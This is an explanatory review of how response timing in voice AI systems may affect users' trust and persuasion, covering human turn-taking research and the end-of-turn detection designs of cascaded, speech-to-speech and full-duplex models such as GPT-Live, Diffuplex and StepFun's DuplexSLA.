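# Human-like conversational timing in voice AI and its effects on trust and persuasion

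## The question and the ideas it depends on

Conversational timing is the pattern of when speakers start, pause and stop. People coordinate it closely with one another, and voice AI systems have recently come close to human speed. Suppose someone asks such a system whether two medicines are safe to take together, and it answers, "Yes, that's fine." If the answer comes after 0.2 seconds, about the pause people usually leave between speakers, the listener may think the system is sure of its facts, or may suspect that it hasn't considered the question. After 1 second, the same words can sound thoughtful or slightly reluctant. After 4 seconds, the listener might imagine careful checking or a bad connection. The words, the voice and the truth of the answer are the same each time. The question is whether such differences in timing change how much people trust a voice system and how easily it persuades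 them.

Existing research gives some support to several of these readings. For *Hear You in Silence* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues built a text chatbot that varies its pauses to suit what the user has written. They summarise earlier findings that an overly quick reply can feel mechanical and shallow, while persistently slow replies confuse and irritate people. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that in live conversations with virtual agents (computer-generated characters), longer delays lowered ratings of engagement and competence and raised discomfort.

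More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week "using features like Voice and Dictation", according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (July 2026). Dictation only turns speech into text, so the number who hold spoken conversations must be smaller, but OpenAI did not give a separate figure. In the same announcement, OpenAI launched GPT-Live, a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time.

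### Terms

A *turn* is a stretch of talk by one speaker before another takes over. The *gap* is the silence between the end of one speaker's turn and the start of the next. If the second speaker starts early, the overlap counts as a negative gap. *Response latency* is the gap before the system's turn, measured from the end of the user's turn to the first sound of the system's reply. The user determines the gaps before their own turns.

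The effect of some sounds depends on their timing. A *backchannel* is a short sound, such as "mhmm", that a listener makes to show they are listening without taking the turn. A *filler*, such as "um" or "let me see", holds the turn while the speaker prepares. Fillers make latency awkward to measure. If a system produces "let me see" after 0.3 seconds, its response latency is 0.3 seconds, even if the user waits 3 seconds for the answer.

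The remaining terms describe what timing might change. *Perceived sincerity* is how much a listener thinks a speaker means what they say. *Anthropomorphism* is attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to a machine. *Trust* is a user's belief that a system is dependable or well-meaning, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. *Reliance* is acting on a system's output, so researchers measure it by observing what users do. A *persuasive effect* is the change in attitude or behaviour that a conversation causes, compared with a control group.

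Trust, reliance and persuasion can easily occur separately. In the opening example, a person who rates the system as highly dependable shows trust, and one who takes both medicines shows reliance. Someone with no pharmacist to ask might take both without much trust in the system. To find a persuasive effect, an experimenter would have to show that people who had the conversation moved further towards thinking the combination safe than similar people who did not.

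### The causal chain

The concern about human-like timing is that well-timed replies make a system seem human or sincere. Users would then trust it more, and that trust would give its statements more influence over what they believe and do.

Each link in this chain needs its own evidence. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with a text chatbot and 3,500 people across ten countries. Their results show how an earlier link can hold while a later one fails. In the first experiment, they asked 1,100 people what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 22.5% mentioned response speed, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul. This is decent evidence that people notice speed when they judge how human a chatbot is, at least in text.

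In their second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made the chatbot more or less humanlike. The most humanlike version scored about 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike. Participants then played a trust game, in which they chose how many of 100 points to give the AI. The amounts hardly differed between the most and least humanlike versions, with a gap of 0.002 standard deviations, and the team could rule out an effect as large as 0.2. People did write more messages to the humanlike version. The researchers suggest that trust depends on whether a system seems competent and seems to share the user's goals, and that their design changes did not change those judgements.

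This is a problem for the simple version of the chain, but it does not refute it. The conversations were in text and covered everyday subjects such as food, and a few minutes' chat about cooking gives people little reason for trust or distrust. The overall result may also hide differences between countries. In exploratory comparisons, humanlike design was associated with higher self-reported trust in Brazil, and one version of it was associated with lower trust in Japan, but these estimates are rough because each condition had only about 100 people per country.

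Even if every link holds, the effect at the far end could be small. In the simplest case, where each link is linear and timing has no other route to influence, the total effect is the product of the links. Three links of 0.3 standard deviations each, which would be respectable findings on their own, multiply to

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.

An experiment would need more than 20,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size. A study of a few hundred people that finds no persuasive effect of timing therefore provides little evidence about whether the chain exists, but some evidence about how much it matters for any one conversation.

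Timing might also affect belief directly, rather than by making a system seem human. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that delay changed how thoughtful an AI assistant's output seemed to people, regardless of its content. Trust ratings stayed high even with delays of 20 seconds. One possible reason is the *effort heuristic*, the tendency to judge a product better when it seems to have taken more work. Users could apply this heuristic to a system they see purely as a machine. If this also happens in spoken conversation, a slow reply could make a system seem less human but its answer more believable, and the two effects would work in opposite directions in any measure of overall influence.

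### Whether people treat machines as people

Much of the reasoning about human-like timing is based on how people behave with one another. Whether that is justified depends on how people respond to machines, which has long been disputed.

The best-known position is the *computers are social actors* account, which Clifford Nass and his colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1990s. Reeves and Nass (1996) described people's dealings with computers and other media as "fundamentally social and natural". On this account, users apply social rules to computers even though they know computers have no feelings. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called this mindless because the machine gives enough social cues to trigger a habit learned with people, and the user follows the habit without asking whether it fits. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), the effects appeared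 even when users explicitly denied that computers deserved social treatment.

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an early experiment on influence, in which 56 students ranked twelve items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views about the items with a computer and ranked them again. The computer's ranking was a fixed reshuffling of the student's own, so every student faced the same amount of disagreement. The experimenters told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. Those students moved their final rankings significantly closer to the computer's and rated its information as better, although the computer presented identical information to everyone. Calling the student and computer the "blue team" had no effect on its own. The shared evaluation changed how much students followed the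 advice without changing the advice's quality, and timing would need to have the same kind of effect to make a voice AI more persuasive.

The rival view is that people hold separate expectations of machines. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, argue that after decades of living with computers, people have developed scripts for dealing with them. A script is a learned sequence of actions for a familiar situation, and users may follow their scripts for computers as mindlessly as their scripts for people. Research on speech interfaces has a related idea, the *partner model*, which is a person's beliefs about what their dialogue partner can do. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues, 2023) describes people as starting with a model based on experience and stereotype, then updating it during the conversation. Earlier researchers found that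 users often treat machines as "at-risk" listeners, likely to misunderstand, and so simplify their speech.

Doyle and colleagues found that ratings of speech interfaces fall into three separate groups: competence and dependability, human-likeness, and flexibility. "Efficient" belongs to the first group, so a quick reply could well make a voice system seem more efficient without making it seem more like a person.

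The most direct challenge to the social-actors account is a failed replication. In a 1994 experiment with only ten people in each condition, people who had worked with a computer tutor rated it higher when they answered on that computer (5.6 on average) than on an identical one in the next room (4.5), as if to spare its feelings. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both rooms. She suggests that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once it becomes familiar.

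The numbers alone might be a reason not to rely too heavily on this, because the modern scores match the *polite* condition of the original. Heyselaar raises the possibility that participants assumed the two computers shared data over a network, and so were polite to both. Even if her own reading is right, the account could still hold for voice AI. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* makes that argument for chatbots, because they are still an emerging technology and give richer social cues than a desktop computer.

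Other recent evidence suggests, though not consistently, that people have different expectations of machines and humans. *One size fits all?* reports that people did not show robots the consideration they show other people on a standard task. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examined what people consider acceptable in economic games, in two experiments with 2,658 people. Participants thought it more acceptable to reject a generous offer if a language model had made it on someone's behalf, but for low offers they applied the same standard to models and humans.

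*Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) compared 15,881 text conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 between people. When a person hedged or softened their language, the other person's next turn tended to match their style and wording more closely, but when ChatGPT did so, the user's next turn tended to match less closely. These correlations come from two rather different sets of conversations, one of them between peers who had been given reading material to discuss, so they cannot show that the same cue causes opposite reactions. But they make it risky to assume that a cue means the same thing when a machine produces it.

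None of these studies varied the timing of a machine's speech. The two views lead to different predictions about the 4-second pause. If people carry over their habits from human conversation, they should hear the pause as doubt or reluctance. If they have separate expectations for machines, they may assume only that the computer is busy. An experimenter could test this by playing the same recorded exchange, with the same gaps, to two groups and telling only one of them that the answering voice is a machine. If the gaps shift both groups' judgements in the same way, findings about human timing probably transfer to voice AI; otherwise, those findings are mainly a source of hypotheses.

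Measurement is another complication. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, distinguish *mindful* anthropomorphism, where someone deliberately ascribes human traits to a thing, from *mindless* anthropomorphism, which is automatic. A questionnaire that asks "how humanlike was it?" is better at detecting the mindful kind. A user could answer "not at all" and still have reacted to a well-timed "mhmm" much as they would to a person's.

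### Timing and the things that change with it

Timing is when a system makes a sound. Voice quality is how the voice sounds, including its clarity and naturalness. Speaking rate is how fast the words come within a turn, and wording is the choice of words. Any of these can make a machine seem more or less human, though not necessarily to the same degree. Lombard and Xu class a human-sounding voice among the strongest social cues, enough on its own to provoke a social response, and treat language as a weaker one. They mention response timing only as one of several cues that together make a system seem interactive. Nass and a colleague once used speaking rate, along with volume and pitch, to make computer voices seem introverted or extroverted.

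Aspects of conversational timing can overlap with one another and with wording. Adding "let me see" to a reply shortens the silence but also changes the wording, so an experiment on fillers never tests timing alone. Speaking faster doesn't change response latency, but it makes the answer end sooner.

Commercial upgrades to voice AI change several things at once. OpenAI reported that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to its previous voice mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. But the new system also gave smarter answers, and the launch included remastered voices, so the preference does not measure the effect of timing alone.

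Academic studies can have the same difficulty. In *Beyond Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 49 people talk to three voice assistants with added delays of 0, 4.5 and 9 seconds. The assistant with no delay also had a clear voice and a warm manner, and it repaired its errors. The one with the 9-second delay was irritable and unhelpful, could give answers up to six times as long, and spoke through background noise with breaks in the audio. Ma and colleagues combined these traits to create good and bad experiences, because they wanted to find out whether users' speech reveals how satisfied they are. The design was sensible for that purpose, but it means that no difference between the assistants can be attributed to delay. The humanlike chatbot of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues has a milder version of the problem, since its response speed varied together with an informal tone, a human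 name and emoji.

An experimenter can isolate timing in recordings by changing only the length of the silences. This is harder in live conversation, because a user who has waited 4 seconds may say something different next, which can change the system's reply. Experimenters usually address this by assigning delays at random and keeping the model, voice and instructions fixed. Any later differences in wording are then effects of the delay and part of what the experiment measures.

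## How people time their turns

People in ordinary conversation mostly talk one at a time and leave little silence between turns, even though they don't settle beforehand who will speak, in what order or for how long. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson proposed an explanation in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), working from audio recordings of everyday talk. They looked for rules that would hold for any speakers and any subject. Later researchers have mostly either built on their explanation or argued with it.

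### The rules for taking a turn

On their account, speakers build turns from units, which can be sentences, clauses, phrases or single words. Before a unit ends, a listener can usually tell roughly what it will take to finish it. The place where a unit could end is a *possible completion point*. "Are you coming on Friday?" has one after "coming" and another after "Friday".

A person who gets a turn has the right to one unit. At its first possible completion point, these rules apply in order:

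1. If the current speaker has chosen who goes next, for instance by asking someone a question, that person has both the right and the obligation to speak.
2. If the current speaker has chosen nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue.

If the current speaker continues, the rules apply again in the same order at each possible completion point until someone else takes over.

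Gaps stay short because a listener who wants to speak without an invitation has to come in right at the completion point or may lose the turn to someone quicker. The same pressure causes overlaps. Two listeners may both start as early as they can, or one may come in on time while the speaker is still drawing out the last word or adding "please" or "sir". These overlaps tend to be brief because the current speaker was about to stop anyway, and when two people start together, one usually drops out.

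When only two parties are talking, such as a person and a voice assistant, a question always makes it the other party's turn to speak. That party is therefore responsible for any silence after the question, and the silence can affect how they come across in a way that silence after a passing remark doesn't.

Under these rules, a speaker may continue only once the others have passed up their chance to speak, so silences within one person's talk should last longer than gaps between speakers. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, cite a corpus study that found this, with a difference of about 140 milliseconds (ms). This is a problem for any machine that relies on silence to decide whether the user has finished, because a long silence may be a pause within the user's turn.

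### How long the gaps are

Anthropologists had reported large cultural differences in the pace of conversation. To test those reports, Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn taking in conversation*, timed responses to yes–no questions in video recordings from ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. Speakers of all ten tended to avoid both overlap and long silence. The average response came 208 ms after the question, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, and the language averages ran from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish.

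Those averages understate how often people answer at once. The most common response time was between 0 and 200 ms in each language and 0 across the whole sample, according to a passage of the study quoted in *Speaker-change offsets* (2013), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. English speakers averaged 236 ms, but their median was 0, so at least half of their responses had begun by the time the question ended. A smaller number of slow responses raised the average. Some of this speed is due to the method, because the team counted nods and audible breaths as the start of a response, and the first word could come later.

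Yes–no questions are only one kind of exchange, but their timing seems fairly typical. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* reports no significant difference between their timing and that of a random sample of Dutch turns.

Other samples give both shorter and longer gaps. *Human turn-taking development* cites an average of 59 ms across 24 languages, while *Expanded transition spaces* gives an average of 750 ms for 62 question–answer pairs in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. Research teams define and measure turns differently, so none of these figures is strictly comparable with the 208 ms. The Garrwa average also comes from a small set of recordings, but it is still a reason to doubt that one gap suits every language. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* reports that the most common gap in sign languages is also about 200 ms, which suggests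 that the pace doesn't depend on using the voice.

The spread within a language is much larger than the differences between most of these averages. Heldner and Edlund (2010), in *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, measured about 61,000 speaker changes in Dutch, Swedish and Scottish English. In all three, the most common interval was a gap of about 200 ms. But about 40% of the changes were overlaps and, depending on the language, 18–30% took longer than 500 ms and 5–18% took longer than a second. In the Dutch recordings the standard deviation was 661 ms, more than three times the most common gap, even though that dataset left out any gap or overlap longer than 2 seconds. By this measure, taking 1 second to answer the question about the two medicines would be slow but not strange, while taking 4 seconds would be very unusual.

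Heldner and Edlund treat this spread as evidence against the idea that speakers aim for no gap and no overlap. Fewer than 1% of speaker changes came within 10 ms of that target, and they argue that such practised speakers wouldn't miss it nearly every time. Levinson and Torreira reply that 10 ms is too strict a test. Some English consonants contain 60 to 80 ms of silence, and listeners don't notice a gap or overlap shorter than about 120 ms.

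Levinson and Torreira also examined 348 telephone conversations in English. Overlaps made up 30% of speaker changes, yet both people were talking at once only 3.8% of the time. In a sample of 200 overlaps, 73% involved a backchannel or a brief agreement such as "right", which listeners don't treat as a bid for the turn. The long gaps, by contrast, depend on how hard a reply is to prepare and on what the reply will be.

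### Why listeners have to predict

A gap of 200 ms is too short to prepare a reply. In picture-naming experiments that Levinson and Torreira cite, people take about 600 ms after seeing a picture to start saying a single word. They spend roughly 175 ms working out what the picture shows, 75 ms finding the word, 80 ms retrieving its sounds, 125 ms arranging them into syllables and 145 ms preparing the movements of speech.

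Suppose someone gives a one-word answer after a gap of 200 ms. Counting from the moment the other person stopped talking, planning began at

200 − 600 = −400 ms,

or 400 ms before the other person stopped. For a sentence the lead is longer. People who have to describe a simple scene take about 1,500 ms to begin, which would put the start of planning 1,300 ms before the end of the other person's turn. Uninterrupted stretches of speech in the telephone calls lasted 1,680 ms on average. A listener would therefore be preparing the reply after hearing less than a quarter of such a stretch.

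These figures may be too high for conversation, where the subject is already familiar and the question often supplies part of the answer. But Levinson and Torreira think that speakers probably can't speed up the steps from retrieving the sounds onwards. Those steps take 350 ms, so to reply after a 200 ms gap, even someone who had already chosen the word would have to start them 150 ms before the other person finished. *Timing in Conversation* describes a case where starting early is easy, in which a café customer needs to hear little more than "What can …?" to know that the barista is ready for the order.

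Heldner and Edlund are less convinced that prediction explains the timing. Under ideal conditions, people can produce a simple vowel about 200 ms after a signal. Between 41% and 45% of the speaker changes in Heldner and Edlund's recordings took longer than that, so in those cases the next speaker could have reacted to the end of the turn rather than predicted it. Levinson and Torreira object that people need about 200 ms just to recognise a silence, and then about 350 ms to choose between just two prepared replies. That makes 550 ms, but at least 70% of speaker changes happen within 500 ms.

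The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Both accept that listeners often predict *what* a speaker will say and prepare a reply early. Heldner and Edlund doubt that listeners can also predict, to a fraction of a second, *when* the speaker will stop, but the model that Levinson and Torreira sketch doesn't really require such precise prediction. In it, listeners prepare a reply as soon as they grasp the point of the turn, then hold it back until they detect signs that the turn is ending.

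Brain recordings support the idea that people start preparing their replies early. Levinson and Torreira describe a quiz experiment in which Bögels and colleagues varied how soon the answer became clear. People could work out the answer early in "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?", while a reordered version kept "007" until the end. Within 500 ms of the point where people could work out the answer, scalp electrodes picked up activity typical of preparing to speak. The team identified that activity by comparing these recordings with others from people who only had to remember the questions.

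Unlike quiz questions, most questions people ask each other don't have one right answer, so people may start planning their replies later in ordinary conversation. In another experiment, people did a second task while listening, and their performance on it dropped most in the last 500 ms of the speaker's turn. Levinson and Torreira conclude that some planning happens early in the turn and some late, and that nobody yet knows how much happens at each point in natural conversation.

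### The cues that a turn is ending

Words and grammar seem to help listeners most in predicting when a turn will end. A sentence that begins with "if" or "either" needs a second part, so a listener knows almost from the start that more is coming. In one experiment that Levinson and Torreira review, people pressed a button when they expected a recorded turn to end. They did just as well when the experimenters removed the changes in pitch, but significantly worse when they heard the pitch with the words masked.

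The recordings without pitch kept other features of delivery, such as the lengthening of final syllables, so the result did not rule out a role for intonation. A later Dutch experiment used questions such as "So you're a student?" and "So you're a student at Radboud University?" The word "student" has a higher pitch and a longer last syllable when it ends the question. When the experimenters spliced that version into the middle of the longer question, people often pressed the button too early. When they cut the longer question off after "student", leaving it grammatically complete but without the final intonation, people pressed about 400 ms after the end, as if reacting to silence. With the final intonation, they pressed after about 100 ms. Listeners probably use grammar to identify where a turn could end, and intonation to help judge whether it will end there.

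No single sound has a fixed meaning. In English, a rising pitch can end a question or show that a statement will continue. Listeners have to work out what the speaker is doing, and they do so quickly. "I have a credit card" can be an answer to a question about payment, a refusal of a loan, or an offer to help someone with no money. In an experiment with those three contexts, listeners' brain activity often differed by context within the first 400 ms of the sentence. When the end of a turn was easy to guess, signs of preparation appeared about 1,200 ms before the turn ended.

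The evidence that gaze helps people time their turns is weaker. Speakers tend to look away from a listener and then back, and some early researchers thought that looking back might hand over the turn. Levinson and Torreira find this hard to substantiate, and they cite newer work in which gaze seems to open and close longer sequences of talk instead. Stivers and colleagues did find faster responses when the questioner was looking at the person they had asked, so gaze may speed up answers. But it can't be essential, because people manage well on the telephone, where several studies have found even shorter gaps. The lack of gaze therefore shouldn't prevent voice AI, which often has only sound to go on, from timing its turns well.

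### What a late reply means

In 195 responses from telephone calls, Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, found no systematic difference between the most common timings of acceptances and refusals, although people often say that refusals come more slowly. Refusals and other unwelcome responses clearly outnumbered welcome ones only among gaps of 700 ms or more.

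Many refusals therefore come as promptly as acceptances, and a listener can infer less from a quick start than is usually claimed. A gap of 700 ms is better evidence, and it suggests a refusal. Levinson and Torreira report from corpus research that once a gap passes about 300 ms, a plain acceptance becomes less likely and a "yes, but …" reply becomes more likely. The ten-language study also found that answers confirming what the questioner had asked came faster than answers that did not.

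People act on these patterns before they hear the reply. Levinson and Torreira reproduce a telephone call in which a man asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday. After 2 seconds of silence, he answers his own question with "Probably not." The silence alone had changed what he expected. They also cite experiments in which listeners began to draw unwelcome conclusions once a gap reached 600 ms.

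A long gap is still ambiguous, because longer and more complicated answers also take more preparation. Listeners have to judge whether the delay means reluctance, using the question and what they know of the speaker. Users have less information for making that judgment when a voice assistant hesitates.

The connection can also create delays that nobody intended. Suppose a video call takes 150 ms to carry sound in each direction. Ana finishes a remark, and Ben hears the end of it 150 ms later. He leaves a normal gap of 200 ms and replies, and his voice takes another 150 ms to reach her. Ben has left a gap of 200 ms, but Ana has heard one of

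150 + 200 + 150 = 500 ms.

If Ana stops waiting for a reply after 400 ms and carries on talking, her voice reaches Ben when he is already 200 ms into his reply. Each then hears the other interrupt, although both followed the rules of turn-taking. Network delay also makes a voice assistant slower to respond, and the user cannot distinguish that delay from the time the system spent preparing its answer.

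### What human-like timing has to mean

Heldner and Edlund point out that no constant target, whether 0 or 200 ms, fits the gaps people leave between turns. In the research they review, people leave shorter gaps in arguments than in friendly conversations and longer ones when a task is harder, and their gaps become closer in length to those of whoever they are talking to. Gaps also differ between languages, so one that is ordinary in Danish would be slow in Japanese. A machine that waited 200 ms before every reply would match the most common human gap but not this variation.

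Heldner and Edlund also suggest, from introspection rather than measurement, that whether a gap is appropriate depends on the exchange. People expect a greeting to be returned almost at once, and a delay of a second or two changes what the reply means, but an answer to a complex question can sound insincere if it comes too soon.

To time its replies as people do, a voice AI has to fit each gap to the language, the question and the answer it is about to give. Matching the overall spread of human gaps is not enough. A system that drew each gap at random from Heldner and Edlund's recordings would closely match that spread over a thousand replies, but it would sometimes wait 900 ms before agreeing to set an alarm, which might sound like reluctance, and sometimes start explaining a medical result before the user had finished asking about it. People do part of this fitting without trying, because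 harder answers take them longer to prepare. A machine's delays depend on its own processing, which may be slow for an easy question and fast for a hard one.

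## How voice AI systems time their replies

How soon a voice AI replies depends largely on how it determines that the user has finished speaking, a step engineers call *end-of-turn detection*. People do this by following the grammar, intonation and point of a turn while the speaker is still talking. Voice systems have three main designs, each of which handles the end of a turn differently.

### Cascaded systems

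A *cascaded system* runs three models in sequence. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. OpenAI says the first version of ChatGPT's voice mode worked this way. In most such systems, a separate detector tells speech from silence, and the language model starts only when a silence has lasted for a set time, called the *silence threshold*.

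The recogniser passes only text to the language model, so the user's tone of voice is lost. Many working systems use this design anyway. Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira (2026) explain in *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation* that the design gives developers clearer control over safety, the system's role and its use of outside tools.

The response latency of a cascade is a sum of separate delays, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose the silence threshold is 600 ms. After that, the recogniser takes 100 ms to settle on its final text, the language model takes 300 ms to produce its first token (a word or part of a word), and the synthesiser takes 150 ms to turn the opening words into sound. The network adds 100 ms in total. The user then waits

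600 + 100 + 300 + 150 + 100 = 1,250 ms.

Only the first token counts, because the language model can write the rest of the reply while the synthesiser is speaking the beginning.

The threshold makes up 48% of this total, twice as much as the language model. Doubling the language model's speed would save only 150 ms. Even if recognition, writing and synthesis took no time, the user would still wait 700 ms, which is about when a gap between people starts to suggest a refusal. A developer could instead have the models start work as soon as the user goes quiet, and discard the result if the user carries on. Their 550 ms of work would then fit inside the 600 ms wait, and the reply would arrive after 700 ms, with the threshold making up 86% of the delay. Faster computers can shorten all the other steps but not the threshold, because the system spends that time collecting evidence that the user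 has finished.

Real cascades can be much slower than this. Okafuji and colleagues put a small humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping mall to give visitors directions. When it went straight to its answer, it took 2.45 s on average to start, not counting the time before the recogniser's text appeared. The robot used a model that predicts from sound when the user is about to stop, rather than a silence threshold, and waited for the recogniser's final text only when that prediction was uncertain. Replies that followed a prediction started after 2.20 s and those that waited for the final text started after 3.13 s, although the uncertain cases may also have been harder in other ways.

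### Turn-based speech-to-speech models

A *turn-based speech-to-speech model* is a single model that takes in the user's audio and produces its reply as audio. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, the predecessor of GPT-Live, worked this way. Using one model instead of three reduces the delay from hand-offs between models, and the model can in principle respond to how the user says something as well as to the words.

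This design still can't start a reply until the user's turn is over. Advanced Voice Mode relied on silence to judge this, so it could mistake a short pause or background noise for the end of a turn and interrupt. In the invented example, this design might shorten the 550 ms of computing but would not change the 600 ms threshold.

Developers can replace the silence detector with a *semantic* one, which also checks whether the user's words seem complete. For example, "Can I take these with" is clearly unfinished, however long the silence after it. This prevents many interruptions, but the extra caution can delay the system's replies, as the measurements below show.

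### Full-duplex models

A *full-duplex model* listens and speaks at the same time instead of waiting for a turn to end. These models usually divide time into short slices. In each slice, the model takes in the latest piece of the user's audio and outputs a piece of its own, often silence. It starts a reply, stays quiet or says "mhmm" by choosing what to output in the next slice.

*DuplexSLA* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company StepFun that divides time into 160 ms slices. In each slice, the model produces speech or silence and can also write up to ten tokens of text on a separate channel, which it uses to call other software and to write labels that govern its timing. If the user says "You are right" while the model is talking, the model labels this a backchannel and keeps talking. If the user continues with "but the project schedule is tight", the model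 labels the remark an interruption and stops.

The model has to finish each piece of output before the next slice is due, which is why StepFun's model can write no more than ten tokens at a time. Chen, Ku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Full-Duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* that this time limit has held back the quality of full-duplex models' answers. On VoiceBench, which tests voice assistants on knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and safety, the best turn-based model in their comparison scored 90.5 out of 100 and the best existing full-duplex model scored 58.1.

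The Diffuplex model separates the decision of when to speak from the decision of what to say. Every 80 ms it predicts one of four states: listening, speaking, taking the turn or giving it up. When it predicts taking the turn, a second process drafts a block of 256 tokens at once, then refines it over repeated passes. It finalises the first eight tokens within four passes and sends them to a speech synthesiser while it refines the rest. This version of Diffuplex scored 82.3 on VoiceBench, so full-duplex timing no longer has to come with much weaker answers.

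A cascade can work in full duplex too. *DuplexCascade* (Yang, Fujita and Sudo, 2026) removes the silence detector and has the recogniser send its text to the language model every 0.6 s, whether or not the user has finished. Each time, the language model first produces a marker showing, for example, that the user is still speaking, has finished, or is interrupting. The team trained it to produce these markers on 50,000 written dialogues with simulated pauses and interruptions added.

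Full-duplex models don't have to wait a fixed time before speaking, but they still have to determine whether a silence is the end of the user's turn. When they get this wrong, they talk over a user who has only paused or leave a finished question unanswered.

### The trade-off in detecting the end of a turn

Suppose someone says, "Can I take these tablets," stops for 700 ms to read a label, and adds, "with the ones I got last week?" A system with a 600 ms threshold will start answering the wrong question. Raising the threshold to 1,000 ms prevents that, but every other reply comes 400 ms later, including replies to people who had obviously finished. A shorter threshold gives faster replies but causes more interruptions. Because people's pauses within a turn tend to last longer than the gaps between speakers, no threshold avoids both interruptions and slow replies. A semantic detector may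 not help in this example, since "Can I take these tablets" is a complete question.

Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off in GPT-Realtime-1.5, a turn-based model that OpenAI sells to developers. They counted a reply as correct if it began no earlier than 0.2 s before the user finished speaking. When set to reply after a short silence, the model took 0.83 s on average and was correct 85.5% of the time. With semantic detection, it took 1.57 s and was correct 96.5% of the time. The difference in accuracy was largest for speech with hesitations, where semantic detection cut errors from 20% to 4%.

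Training full-duplex models involves the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues made two versions of Diffuplex, one trained on Fisher, a large collection of recorded telephone conversations. They tested both on Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of recordings used to check, among other things, whether a system starts talking when the user pauses mid-turn. The version trained on Fisher replied faster to finished turns (0.396 s versus 0.536 s), but it broke into more of the pauses in computer-generated speech (68% versus 38%). In recordings of real people, it broke into 67% of pauses, versus 43% for the other version.

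To explain why learning from human conversation made the model interrupt more, Chen and colleagues suggest that fast-paced talk teaches a model to react to silence itself. People on the telephone can answer quickly because they have usually understood where the turn is going, and a model might learn to answer as quickly without that understanding. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but other models trained on similar recordings, including Moshi and PersonaPlex, behave the same way.

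The table gives results from the same comparison, from fastest to slowest.

| System | Reply latency (s) | Finished turns answered | Pauses interrupted (computer-generated speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0.07 | 99% | 58% |
| Moshi | 0.27 | 94% | 99% |
| Diffuplex, with Fisher | 0.40 | 93% | 68% |
| Nemotron VoiceChat | 0.45 | 82% | 15% |
| Diffuplex, without Fisher | 0.54 | 100% | 38% |
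| Lychee-FD | 0.84 | 98% | 10% |
| Freeze-Omni | 0.95 | 34% | 64% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 1.03 | 83% | 21% |

The fastest systems interrupt often, but slow systems can too. Freeze-Omni, which depends on a separate detector for the ends of turns, replies slowly, yet it interrupts during most pauses and misses most finished turns. Nemotron VoiceChat replies quickly and interrupts little, but it left 18% of finished turns unanswered, and a system can reduce its interruptions simply by speaking less.

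Yang and colleagues varied how often DuplexCascade's recogniser passes on its text, from every 0.3 s to every 1.8 s. Longer intervals always slowed replies, but accuracy, averaged over pauses, backchannels, finished turns and interruptions, improved up to 1.2 s and then got worse. They chose 0.6 s as a compromise. At that setting, their most accurate version interrupted 6% of computer-generated pauses but took 1.72 s to answer in recordings of real conversation. A version also trained to produce backchannels answered in 0.57 s but interrupted 34% of the pauses.

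These are all compromises between speed and accuracy for a given amount of information about the user's turn. A system that uses the information better can improve both, and StepFun's model seems to be an example. It replied after about 0.30 s and was correct in 94% of cases, close to the accuracy of GPT-Realtime-1.5's slow setting at a fifth of the delay. Its training included about 36,000 hours of speech with pauses, interruptions and backchannels. However, Zhang and colleagues designed the test as well as the model, and they trained the model on the same situations that the test covers. The commercial systems' delays also probably include some network time, which is why Chen and colleagues left such systems out of their own comparison.

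StepFun's model was also quicker to carry out spoken requests such as turning on the air conditioning. It issued the command after 0.64 s on average, compared with 2.77 s for a cascade, but got 86% of requests right, compared with the cascade's 91%. The cascade waits for the whole request, which still helps when the request is complicated. When one request involved several actions, the cascade got 89% right and StepFun's model got 75%.

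### GPT-Live and its rivals

GPT-Live brought the full-duplex design to ChatGPT users in July 2026. The model chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user is talking, and it stays silent if the user asks it to.

OpenAI's second change was delegation. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a slower model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps talking until the result comes back. GPT-Live can therefore start its reply straight away, whereas a slow language model in a cascade delays the first sound. People often take longer to start answering harder questions, but GPT-Live's response latency need not depend on difficulty, so the user has to judge difficulty from how long the answer itself takes.

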